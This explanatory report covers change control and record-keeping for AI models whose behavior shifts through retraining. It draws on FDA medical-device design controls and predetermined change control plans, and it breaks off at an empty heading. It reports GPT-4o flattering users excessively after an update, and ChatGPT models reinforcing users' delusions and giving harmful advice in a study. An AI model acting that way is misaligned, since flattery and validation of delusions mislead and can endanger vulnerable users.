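# Documentation and change control for AI systems whose behavior shifts through retraining

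## How retraining changes a model, and what records are for

Change control is the practice of describing, assessing, testing, approving and recording a change to a product before the change reaches users. Medical device makers work under rules that require it. Developers of general-purpose AI models (models that learn from broad data and can do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) change their products much more often, and outsiders can rarely see a comparable record of what changed.

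Many of those changes come from retraining, which is any further training that alters a model's internal numbers, from a small adjustment to a complete new run. A retrained model may get better at what its developer meant to improve and worse at something nobody tested. If someone is then harmed, the developer, a court or a regulator will want to know what changed, why the behavior appeared and who allowed the release. Most of the answers depend on what people wrote down at the time, but finding out why the behavior appeared takes more than those records.

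### Where a model's behavior comes from

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights automatically in many small steps to raise or lower a measured quantity called the training objective, such as a score for good answers or the error in the model's predictions. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, and releasing a new version of a model usually means putting a new checkpoint into service.

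The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual steps in developing a model. Developers first collect and clean data, removing duplicates and some harmful material. In pretraining, the network then processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. For text, the objective is typically to predict what comes next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been specifically trained to answer people.

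Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or with a chosen reward. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply examples of good answers and train the model to produce similar ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. The choice of examples matters because the model picks up their tone and habits along with their content.

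In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training step makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The model has no example answer to copy. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, among others. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior at the end of training. A developer can therefore change what a model is rewarded for by giving one signal more weight, without changing the training data.

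People use AI models as part of larger systems. ChatGPT, for example, joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat interface, web access and other software. Such a system normally includes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words. It often also includes filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. Engineers can edit a system prompt in minutes, which changes the model's behavior without changing its weights. OpenAI did this as a quick remedy late on a Sunday night in April 2025, after an update had made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, flatter users excessively. It began restoring the earlier model on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

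### One name, several models

Because pretraining is so expensive, developers keep a released model current mostly by fine-tuning it again. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same product name. Some model names are aliases, which the provider may openly redirect to a newer model, while a pinned version is a name that the provider promises will keep pointing to the same model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a redirection of the alias "chat-latest" on November 24, 2026, with the notice that the model behind it "will be regularly updated".

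The effect on behavior can be large. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to users who drift into delusional or conspiratorial thinking, using a second language model to play the user in 20-turn conversations. For the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest", they compared their own runs from early October 2025 with mid-August runs from an existing benchmark, Spiral-Bench, that used the same 14 opening messages. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior (flattery, escalation, reinforcing delusions, harmful advice) as positive behavior (pushing back, calming things down, changing the subject, pointing to outside help). By October it showed more positive behavior than negative.

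An automated grader produced both of those figures. The human graders who read the October conversations saw a milder tilt toward positive behavior, with an average intensity of 5.05 per turn against 1.95 for negative behavior. GPT-4o, an older model, behaved about the same in both months, which makes it less likely that the change came from a difference in set-up between the two sets of runs. Something behind the name had changed, apparently for the better, so a customer who had tested the model in August held results for a product that no longer existed and could not have learned this from the name.

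Changes of this kind are well known in the field. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, got much better at the same task over the same months, so updates can improve one product while making a related one worse.

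Comparisons like these need a baseline, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues also measured how often a single version's answers changed when they asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A fall of 33 percentage points is much larger than that. For smaller differences, an investigator has to know how much a single version varies before concluding that two versions differ.

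### Changes that are not retraining

A model's answers can get worse because the world has changed while the model has not, though people who notice the decline tend to assume that the developer has retrained it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs and health care infrastructure as causes of what it calls data drift in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025). Data drift is also known as concept drift or model drift, although the 'model drift' label can mislead because these changes occur outside the model.

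In *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) applied a model that outlines the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina, to patients with age-related macular degeneration. Its developers had trained it only on healthy eyes, and in one diseased eye it mislabeled a detachment beneath the retina as the choroid. Fine-tuning on newly labeled scans of diseased eyes largely corrected the error. Drift is often the reason for the next retraining, but retraining risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an ability it had before (here, that would be outlining the choroid in healthy eyes).

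General-purpose models have the same problem when people start using them differently. OpenAI observed in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. An agreeable tone that did little harm when someone wanted help with an essay may do a lot of harm to someone in a crisis, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

Retraining is also commonly confused with serving changes, which are edits to the prompts, default settings, routing rules and software around a model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that the model had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes outside the model's weights. On March 4, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. On March 26, they introduced a bug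 that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour. On April 16, they added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Customers who used the same models directly through the API were unaffected. Because each change affected different users on different dates, the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

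Another result from Kirgis and colleagues shows how much the surrounding layer can matter. They tested GPT-4o in the ChatGPT interface and through the API, which OpenAI presents as two ways to access the same or nearly the same model. Negative behavior was nearly twice as intense through the API, and the version in the chat interface referred users to outside help about 40 times as often. File format can also have an effect. When Ong and colleagues exported one eye scan in three formats, small pixel differences led the same model to draw different outlines.

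An investigator should look in different places for each kind of change. Retraining leaves traces in training logs and checkpoints, while a serving change leaves traces in configuration files and code histories. Drift may not appear in any change log, because the developer changed nothing. Detecting it requires saved samples of user requests from before and after the drift.

### Four questions after harm

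Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that after an error or harm, organizations often cannot reconstruct which version was live, what data influenced it, who approved its release or why particular changes were made. For a model that changes through retraining, an investigation comes down to four questions:

1. Which version acted?
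2. What had changed since the last version that behaved well?
3. Which of those changes caused the behavior?
4. Who approved the release, and on what evidence?

In one of their invented scenarios, a bank buys access to a general-purpose model, fine-tunes it on customer service transcripts and mortgage policies, and puts it on its website as an assistant. Months later, a customer follows the assistant's guidance and learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage was unsuitable.

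To establish which version acted, the bank needs the exact checkpoint running in that channel that day, the prompt template, the settings that control how varied the answers are, and the switches that determined which customers saw which release. The product name alone is not enough. The supplier may not help much either. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports that none of the 13 providers reviewed published enough to connect a safety evaluation fully to the system in service.

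Listing what had changed means comparing complete descriptions of the version that failed and an earlier version that passed the relevant tests. The bank can do this for its own fine-tuning, but its log won't show whether its supplier altered the underlying model in the same month. Similarly, a signature alone doesn't show whether a manager saw a bad test result and accepted the risk or never received the result. Only a record of what the approver had at the time can show which happened.

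Someone knew the facts about the version, changes and approval at the time and could have recorded them. Those records can then be checked in an audit, in which someone who did not do the work examines whether records are true and procedures were followed. An auditor might compare the stored checkpoint with the one in service, or check whether approval came before the release.

The third question differs from the others because nobody knew the answer at the time of release. It concerns attribution, or which change to the data, objective, code or instructions caused a behavior. Saying that a change caused the assistant's bad advice means, roughly, that the advice would not have appeared if the bank had left that change out and kept everything else the same. That version never existed, so no log can show how it would have behaved. Ojewale and colleagues accept this limit for their own proposal,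 writing that an audit trail can establish the order of events "but not causal explanation". If a new data set went in on Monday and complaints began on Tuesday, the data set is a possible cause, but the timing does not prove it.

Confirming which change caused a problem takes an experiment. Anthropic ran one on the Claude Code system prompt, removing lines to see what each contributed, a method called ablation. In a wider set of tests than it had used before release, one evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on reply length. Weeks of earlier testing had shown nothing wrong. The caching bug took more than a week to find and confirm, in part because two unrelated experiments had hidden it from the company's own staff. In both cases, the change history gave engineers a list of possible causes, but they still had to investigate to find the right one.

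The same method takes far more work for retraining, because removing a data set or a reward signal means training the model again without it, whereas removing a line from a prompt means only rerunning some tests. Changes also interact. OpenAI typically tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them into one update. Its early assessment of the flattering GPT-4o was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have made the model flattering when combined. If so, testing each change alone would miss the problem. No developer will train every combination, since *n* changes, each either included or left out, give 2ⁿ possible models, or 1,024 for ten changes.

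An investigator also cannot safely rule out a change because it seems unrelated to the harm, since experiments have shown that narrow fine-tuning can alter behavior far outside its subject. In practice, investigators will often have to settle for judging which few changes are the most likely causes. Even that requires the old checkpoint, the data and the training settings, because investigators cannot rerun the training without them. An audit and a search for the cause can also have different outcomes. A developer may pass every part of an audit without learning what caused the harm, or may find the cause immediately without knowing who approved the change.

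Medical devices are the natural comparison because their regulators have worked on this problem since 2019, when the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* addressed software whose output for the same input may change after an update. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the older rules assessed a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely unchanged, but that since 2022 a statute has let makers get planned changes approved in advance. The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, but apparently none that uses generative AI. It therefore offers developers of general-purpose models a tested way to keep records and control changes, but has little experience with chatbots.

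## The design records that medical device law requires

Design control is the part of medical device law that requires a manufacturer to write down what a device must do before building it, test the design against that description, and keep the evidence. The first American manufacturing rules for devices, from 1978, had no design controls. Congress authorized them in 1990 after findings that faulty design caused a significant share of device recalls, and American manufacturers have had to follow them since June 1, 1997.

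The Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR) replaced the older text on February 2, 2026. Most of its requirements come from ISO 13485, a 2016 international standard for device makers' quality systems. The FDA incorporated the standard by reference, which gives it the same legal force as the regulation's own text. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar. If the standards body revises ISO 13485, the 2016 edition remains American law until the FDA amends the rule.

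The design requirements apply to every device in the two higher risk classes and to any device in the lowest class that is automated with software. They do not apply to component makers, and under the regulation, software can be a component, so a company that only supplies a trained model to a device maker seems to fall outside the rule. The device maker has to assess that supplier, more closely when the risk is greater.

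### From user need to design file

The steps are easier to follow with an example. Take an invented product, software that flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

FDA officials explained at a January 2026 town hall, published as *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), that design controls do not cover feasibility studies and that a manufacturer should document where research ends and design control begins. The agency also does not expect records of every change proposed very early in the design. Manufacturers must document changes once they have approved their first requirements. This leaves a gap for trained models, because a team may make many experimental training runs before that point without recording them.

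The records start with a user need, such as an emergency doctor's need to learn quickly that a patient's lung has collapsed. Design inputs turn that need into checkable requirements, such as "flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs". The older rule, which Perforce's *FDA Design Controls* quotes, also demanded a way of dealing with incomplete, ambiguous or conflicting requirements.

Design outputs are what the designers produce in response. Greenlight Guru's *The Ultimate Guide To Design Controls For Medical Device Companies* lists specifications, drawings, software requirements and labeling among them. For the X-ray software, they would include the trained weights, the surrounding code and the instructions for hospitals.

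Two kinds of testing follow, verification and validation, which people often confuse. FDA training slides define verification as confirming with objective evidence that the outputs meet the inputs, while validation establishes that the specifications fit the user's needs and the intended use. The X-ray software could pass verification by flagging 93% of collapsed lungs in a test set, but fail validation because its alerts reach the doctor an hour after the patient has left the room.

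Design reviews take place at major decision points. The older rule required each review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The QMSR does not explicitly require this. It requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, and the FDA considers this flexible enough to allow independent review. A signature no longer implies that an independent person looked at the work, so an investigator should check who the reviewers were. Where ISO 13485 requires approval, the record needs a signature and a date.

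Design transfer moves the approved design into production. For software, this mainly means establishing that hospitals receive the same version the company tested. After that, the manufacturer must keep records of design changes for as long as the device is in use. Officials at the FDA town hall said these may be in the design file or in separate change control records, so an investigator should ask for both. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness also needs a new submission to the FDA, unless it falls under a predetermined change control plan that the agency has already authorized.

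The design and development file contains or references all of this, providing a history of the design. A second file, the medical device file, contains the current specifications and procedures for making the product.

The older names for these records are still widely used. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) came out six months before the switch and cites the old section numbers, so readers need to find the current equivalents.

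| Older rule (21 CFR part 820) | Rule since February 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Design controls, 820.30 | Design and development, ISO 13485 clause 7.3 |
| Design input, 820.30(c) | Clause 7.3.3 |
| Design review, 820.30(e) | Clause 7.3.5 |
| Design verification, 820.30(f) | Clause 7.3.6 |
| Design validation, 820.30(g) | Clause 7.3.7 |
| Design history file | Design and development file, clause 7.3.10 |
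| Device master record | Medical device file, clause 4.2.3 |
| Device history record | Device or batch record, clause 7.5.1 |
| Complaint files, 820.198 | Clause 8.2.2 and 820.35(a) |

The FDA's own account keeps the three older files separate, but some trade articles do not. Med Device Online's *Navigating The New Era Of Design Controls For SaMDs*, a guide to software that is itself a medical device, incorrectly states that the medical device file replaces all three.

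### Risks and software versions

Device law defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. The QMSR requires manufacturers to document a process for managing risk and keep records of what they did. Many follow the standard ISO 14971, under which they identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, put controls in place, judge the remaining risk, and update the analysis as reports come in from the field. Officials at the FDA town hall said that the regulation does not require ISO 14971 or numerical estimates of risk, and that manufacturers can use any appropriately validated process.

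The most useful risk document after an injury is probably the risk traceability matrix, a table that links each hazard to the requirement meant to control it and the test that checked the control. Traceability here means that a reader can start from any entry and follow recorded links in both directions.

Software needs one more kind of record because a company can replace every installed copy overnight. IEC 62304, a standard for the life cycle of medical software, calls for documented development activities, traceability and integrated risk management. According to Med Device Online, it specifies the required outputs but not the method, so a team that works in two-week cycles can comply. The QMSR does not incorporate IEC 62304 either, but officials at the FDA town hall said that validating device software requires practices including traceability and configuration management.

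Configuration management means identifying every version of every software item, so that the manufacturer can rebuild the exact product that was running on a given day. For a trained model, the items would have to include the weights, the training code and the version of the data set.

### After something goes wrong

A manufacturer must review every complaint that a device may have failed to meet its specifications. If it decides not to investigate, it must record the reason. If it investigates the complaint or must report it to the FDA, the file must contain the device's name and identifier, the date, the complainant's contact details, the nature of the problem, any reply and any action taken. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) also requires complaint files even for devices exempt from most manufacturing rules.

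Under medical device law, a correction deals with the defective product itself, for example by repairing or withdrawing it, while a corrective action removes the cause to keep the defect from recurring. A preventive action removes the cause of a defect that has not yet occurred. The FDA also expects manufacturers to verify or validate that corrective and preventive actions work and do not harm the finished device. Reverting to last month's model is a correction because it does not address what caused the defect.

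The FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the agency's instructions to its own staff, allows inspectors to examine design records once a device is on the market, or earlier if the manufacturer has taken a step such as applying for authorization. The agency can also demand records remotely. If a company delays or refuses an inspection, the law treats its devices as adulterated, which makes them illegal to sell. A complaint can lead to a "for-cause" inspection. Inspectors then normally cover at least one topic in each of six areas, including design and change control, choosing topics based on the suspected risk.

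Since February 2026, FDA inspectors may also read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the older rule exempted from inspection. Several companies objected that without the exemption these reports would become less complete or less useful. The FDA answered that other countries' regulators already see them. That doesn't resolve the worry about candor, since an employee who expects a regulator to read an audit may well write a blander one.

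Under their instructions, inspectors may not record observations about the adequacy, safety or efficacy of a particular design. They may only fault a company's procedures or its failure to follow them.

### One missed finding, traced through the file

Suppose the X-ray software misses a collapsed lung in a patient with severe scoliosis, a strongly curved spine. The table lists invented examples of the entries an investigator might find.

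| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software misses a collapsed lung and treatment comes late. Severe scoliosis makes a miss more likely. |
| Requirement | The software must flag at least 90% of collapsed lungs, both overall and in patients with severe scoliosis. |
| Data specification | Use 40,000 X-rays for training and a separate set for testing. Both sets must include patients with severe scoliosis. No minimum number. |
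| Test result, version 2.3 | Flagged 558 of 600 collapsed lungs overall (93%), including 7 of the 12 in patients with severe scoliosis (58%). |
| Sign-off | The head of clinical affairs approves release on March 3, with the note "12 cases, too few to judge". |
| Complaint | On June 9, a hospital reports a missed collapsed lung in a patient with severe scoliosis. Version 2.3 was running. |
| Correction | The company warns hospitals not to rely on the software for these patients. |
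| Corrective action | The company adds 1,500 X-rays of patients with scoliosis to the training set, requires 200 such cases in the test set, retrains the model and releases version 2.4. |

An investigator can tell from this that the company foresaw the hazard and set a threshold for it, that version 2.3 missed the threshold, and that a named person knew the result and released it anyway. The investigator can also test the excuse. If the software caught 90% of collapsed lungs in these patients, it would miss five or more out of 12 only about 0.4% of the time. Twelve cases were too few to measure the detection rate precisely, but they were enough to show that it was below 90%.

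The records also show the weakness in the design: the data specification required patients with scoliosis without saying how many, so a handful satisfied it. An FDA inspector could cite the company for releasing a version that failed its own requirement but, under the inspection instructions, not for choosing 90% when 95% would have been safer.

If the hazard entry hadn't mentioned scoliosis, the company would probably not have written a separate requirement for these patients or counted their results separately. Version 2.3 would have passed at 93% with no faults in its file, and the patient would still have been injured. Traceability shows whether a company dealt with the risks it identified, so an investigator looking for risks it missed has to go back to the test images and sort them again.

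Even the complete chain does not show why version 2.3 failed, because the table is consistent with several explanations. The training data may have included too few patients with curved spines, or the people who labeled the images may have made more mistakes on these patients. Shrinking the X-rays may have blurred the thin line at the edge of the lung. The model may also have learned to rely on the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, which would help in most test images but fail in untreated patients.

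With conventional software, the matrix can link a requirement to a particular piece of code, which an engineer can read to find the mistake. A trained model has no part that corresponds to the scoliosis requirement. The same weights serve all the requirements, so the matrix can only link each one to the whole set of weights. In *From Bench to Bedside*, a legal study of health care AI, Solaiman (2025) writes that a court can ask a doctor the reason for a recommendation, whereas even computer scientists can struggle to say why an AI system made one.

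Corrective action therefore requires the company to remove a cause that it can only guess at. Suppose version 2.4 flags 185 of 200 collapsed lungs (92.5%) in patients with severe scoliosis. The company can fairly claim that the fix worked, provided it also checked that results for other patients had not worsened. But it hasn't shown that the shortage of images was the cause, because retraining changes all the weights and might have fixed the fault in some other way. Retraining without the extra X-rays (an ablation) would test that, but the rule requires only evidence that a corrective action is effective.

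### Requirements for open-ended software

Everything in the chain depends on the requirement. "Flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs" was easy to write because the software has a single task. There is no equally obvious requirement for a chatbot that discusses symptoms with patients.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, device regulation specialist Lenz (2026) criticizes an August 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices for not discussing how manufacturers should write design inputs for them. The FDA acknowledges that these devices give varied outputs and may undergo continuous adjustment. Acceptance criteria, the thresholds a device must meet in testing, ought to follow from the design inputs, so Lenz thinks the question of how to write those inputs should arguably come before any discussion of risk categories and test methods.

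The FDA's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) explains that the regulation does not prescribe practices because design controls must apply to such a wide variety of devices. A rule on how to write requirements for a pacemaker would be useless to a maker of surgical gloves. Grant, in *Modernizing Medical Device Design Control*, considers the 1997 guidance increasingly at odds with how companies develop devices, though the freedom it gives manufacturers to choose their own methods has held up better than the rest.

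That freedom only partly answers Lenz, whose complaint concerns the content of the requirements. A manufacturer can make some progress by writing them one hazard at a time. For instance, it could require that the chatbot tell the user to call an ambulance in at least 99% of 1,000 test conversations that describe a stroke. This is an ordinary design input that a verification test can check. But while the X-ray company had to think of scoliosis and perhaps a few dozen other conditions, patients can ask a chatbot about anything, and requirements written this way don't cover conversations that no one foresaw.

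A second problem, according to Lenz, is that the QMSR triggers verification after release when the design changes, but a generative device may drift without any distinct modification. Lenz suggests that predetermined change control plans could help and that the QMSR itself may need updating. The current rule partly addresses the problem, because manufacturers must already collect complaints and other field data and consider them in their risk management. A decline that users notice and report should therefore reach the file, but an unnoticed one may never be recorded, because no design change has obliged the company to test again.

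## Pre-approved change plans for learning medical software

In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a device maker lists changes it expects to make to a product and explains how it will carry out and test each one. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can release those changes without the new submission that a significant change would otherwise need.

Plans are optional, and the FDA reviews them as part of an application to sell a device. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", usually a similar device already on sale. The De Novo route is for less risky devices that have no predicate.

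### From discussion paper to statute

FDA staff proposed change plans in the agency's April 2019 discussion paper on learning software, and the first plans date from 2020. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, notes that the agency accepted plans for some time before Congress explicitly allowed it to. Congress did so on December 29, 2022, by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, the FDA may attach conditions to a plan, such as labeling, performance requirements and notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

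In 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published five guiding principles for these plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users, and written with the product's whole life cycle in mind. The FDA issued draft guidance that year and final guidance in December 2024. Healthcare Dive described the final text as largely consistent with the draft, apart from a new section on version control.

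The current guidance is a reissue, dated August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, reports one change, the removal of references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The December text had cited the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and taken its definition of AI from a 2023 executive order. A footnote had also suggested that companies use the Blueprint's list of personal characteristics, which includes disability and genetic information, when considering which patient groups to include in data collection. If the reissue also dropped that footnote, it removed a recommendation but did not change companies' legal duties.

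The reissued guidance seems to keep the practical provisions of the December text, which therefore remains useful for the details. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the reissue still covers the contents of a plan, labeling, quality system duties and the changes that need a new submission, with a flowchart and example scenarios.

Manufacturers may depart from the FDA's guidance if their approach satisfies the law, but they must follow a plan once the FDA authorizes it. The FDA treats the plan as one of the device's technological characteristics, like its sensors or software.

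### What the company may change

A plan opens with the Description of Modifications, which lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the company expects. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the company can verify and validate. For the invented X-ray software that flags collapsed lungs, "retrain the model to improve it" would be too vague. "Retrain on new X-rays from the same types of machine to detect more collapsed lungs, with no increase in false alarms" is much closer to the FDA's recommendation, although the company would still have to give figures for the expected performance.

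The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable:

- **Performance:** the company retrains the model on new data from the same patient population and the same type of input.
- **Inputs:** the company adds compatible machines or makes a limited addition to the data the model receives, such as the patient's age.
- **Use within a subgroup:** the company retrains the model for some of the patients it already serves, because it now has enough data on them.

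The company must also state whether software will make each change automatically or people will review it. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, including continuous learning, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that companies limit how far an update may go. Companies also choose between global changes, which are the same on every device, and local changes, which adapt the software to one hospital or even one patient. They have to explain which conditions justify local changes. An investigator needs this information early, because two hospitals with the same product may be running different models after a local change.

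The statute bars any plan from taking a device outside its intended use, the general purpose the FDA authorized it for. The FDA says changes should generally also stay within the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. It may accept a few exceptions, such as naming an additional device that works with the product.

In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. It retrains the model on the same images to find collapsed lungs. The company needs a new submission even though the new function is as accurate as the old one, because the plan did not list finding collapsed lungs as a purpose.

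### How the company must make and test the change

The Modification Protocol, the longest part of a plan, describes the methods the company will follow. It has four components. The table gives invented entries for the X-ray software.

| Component | What the company sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect, label, store and separate new data | 3,000 new X-rays from at least five hospitals. Two radiologists label each image and a third settles disagreements. The test set includes at least 200 collapsed lungs in patients with severe scoliosis. |
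| Retraining | Which parts of the software may change, and what starts the process | Only the weights may change. Retraining begins when all 3,000 labeled images are available. |
| Performance evaluation | The tests, statistics and acceptance criteria | The software must flag at least 90% of collapsed lungs, both overall and in patients with severe scoliosis, with no more false alarms than the original version. |
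| Update procedures | How it will release the change, tell users and watch for problems | All hospitals receive the update on the same night, with release notes. Staff track complaints by version and can restore the previous one. |

Data management begins with separate training, tuning, and test data. The FDA defines training data as the data used to build the model, tuning data as the data developers use to choose among a small number of trained models, and test data as the data used to measure the finished product. Machine learning engineers often call the tuning data a "validation set". The FDA avoids that term because "validation" already has another meaning in device law, so a reader of a company's records should check which meaning its engineers intended.

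Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the model. Otherwise they may adapt the model to those cases, and its score will overstate how well it does on new patients. The agency asks how the company will keep the test data separate from the development data through every later version, who could add or delete data without authorization, and how staff would trace a data problem to its source. It also asks how the company will decide the right answer for each case, which the agency calls the reference standard.

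The FDA's questions about retraining cover much of what an investigator would need to repeat the training run. They include which coefficients may change, how the software prepares its input data, the network's structure and settings, and the loss function, which is the error that training tries to minimize. The company also states what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a set date or observed drift.

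During performance evaluation, the company compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If the company compared each update only with the previous one and allowed a loss of two percentage points each time, the detection rate could fall from 90% to 80% over five updates without a failed test.

The company must also test functions that it did not mean to change. The protocol has to state that if the new version fails an acceptance criterion and the company cannot resolve the failure, the company will record the failure and will not release the change. In the X-ray example, version 2.3 missed its threshold for patients with scoliosis. If a plan had made that threshold an acceptance criterion, releasing the version would have departed from the device's authorization, even with the note beside the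 signature.

As an exception, the FDA allows a company to repeat a failed test if it investigates the failure and finds a cause unrelated to the plan's specific contents. That is reasonable if, for example, a technician loaded the wrong files. But each repeat gives a borderline model another chance to pass by luck. A model with a 50% chance of passing one test has an 88% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. An auditor should therefore ask for the failed runs and the reasons for repeating them.

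The update procedures cover the period after release. The FDA asks how users will see which version produced a result, whether they can decline an update, how staff will track injuries by version, and whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version. It also asks whether the company will rerun old patient data through the new model and tell patients if a changed result matters to their care.

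A plan that covers several changes should link each change to the methods that apply to it, and the FDA offers a sample traceability table for this. For each update, the company is meant to produce the same evidence it would otherwise have sent to the agency, but keep it in its quality system, where an inspector can ask for it later.

### Changes that affect one another

In the last part, the Impact Assessment, the company describes the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the protocol will control the risks. The FDA wants the company to compare the unmodified device with versions that each include only one change, discuss how one change affects another, and describe the changes' cumulative effect.

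OpenAI suspected this problem in its flattering version of GPT-4o, where changes that had looked good separately may have done harm together. The FDA's approach reduces the problem but does not remove it. With ten optional changes, assessing each one alone and then all of them together covers only 11 of the 1,023 possible modified versions. This is a good practical reason to keep the list of changes short, although the FDA justifies the limit as a way to make its review efficient.

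The company writes the Impact Assessment before retraining anything, so the assessment can cover only interactions that someone has thought of. Tests on each new version have to catch the rest.

### Deciding whether a change is covered

When a company with an authorized plan wants to make a change, it works through these steps:

1. It checks whether the Description of Modifications lists the change. If not, the ordinary rules apply, and the company must decide whether the change needs a new submission.
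2. If the plan does list the change, the company checks that it followed the Modification Protocol and that the new version met the acceptance criteria.
3. If both are true, it may release the change without a new submission, and it documents the change and its reasoning in its quality system.
4. If the plan lists the change but the company did not follow the protocol, it will very likely need a new submission.

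For any change that does not fit the plan, the company should also reread its Impact Assessment, in case the change undermines the safeguards described there.

In an FDA example, patient monitoring software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Staff who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them, so the maker has a plan to retrain the model on more data. The plan requires the false alarm rate to fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of real cases the software detects, to stay within a set margin of the original device's.

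The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is three percentage points. In this kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, the company estimates the new version's sensitivity minus the old version's and calculates a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The new version passes if the whole range lies above −3 points. An estimate of −0.5 with a range from −2.1 to +1.1 would pass. The same estimate from a smaller test, with a range from −4.0 to +3.0, would fail because a loss of more than three points would be plausible.

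In the FDA's first scenario, false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The company updates the labeling, informs users, records the change and releases the new model.

In another scenario, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the company notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins, which the old one could not do, and wants to advertise this. The FDA says this requires a new submission because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions.

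The second case is more interesting for the study of retraining because the model gained an ability that the company had not trained it for. On these results, the model would also have failed the plan's test, because false alarms had not fallen. If they had fallen, the retrained model would have met every acceptance criterion. The FDA's example does not cover a company that releases such a model without making any claim about the new ability. The plan's tests measure only sensitivity and false alarms, so someone had to look beyond them to notice that anything else had changed.

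A change can also fall outside a plan because of how the company carried it out. In the FDA's ventilator example, a company makes a change listed in its plan, retraining its software for patients with a particular condition, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The company therefore needs a new submission.

### When a company departs from its plan

The FDA counts it as a deviation when a company does not or cannot follow its plan. A company does not deviate if it decides against making a planned change or sends the agency a new submission instead.

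A deviation from the plan would generally make the device both adulterated and misbranded. In food and drug law, these terms can apply even if the device is not contaminated and its label is not false. Shipping an adulterated or misbranded device across state lines for sale is illegal, and the government can seize the products or ask a court for an injunction. A missed acceptance criterion can therefore make a release illegal, when it would otherwise be an internal matter for the company to explain.

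The sanction depends on someone discovering the deviation. The FDA reviews the methods in advance, but not each update before release. If the company later applies to make a change outside the plan, it must summarize the updates it has made, but the agency does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. A thorough check is more likely to happen during an inspection.

A company's quality system can affect whether the FDA approves its change plan. For a device that needs premarket approval, the FDA must refuse the plan if it finds that the company's manufacturing methods or controls break the quality system rules. For a 510(k) device, it can refuse on this ground only if the violations are substantially likely to present a serious risk to health.

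### Version numbers and labels

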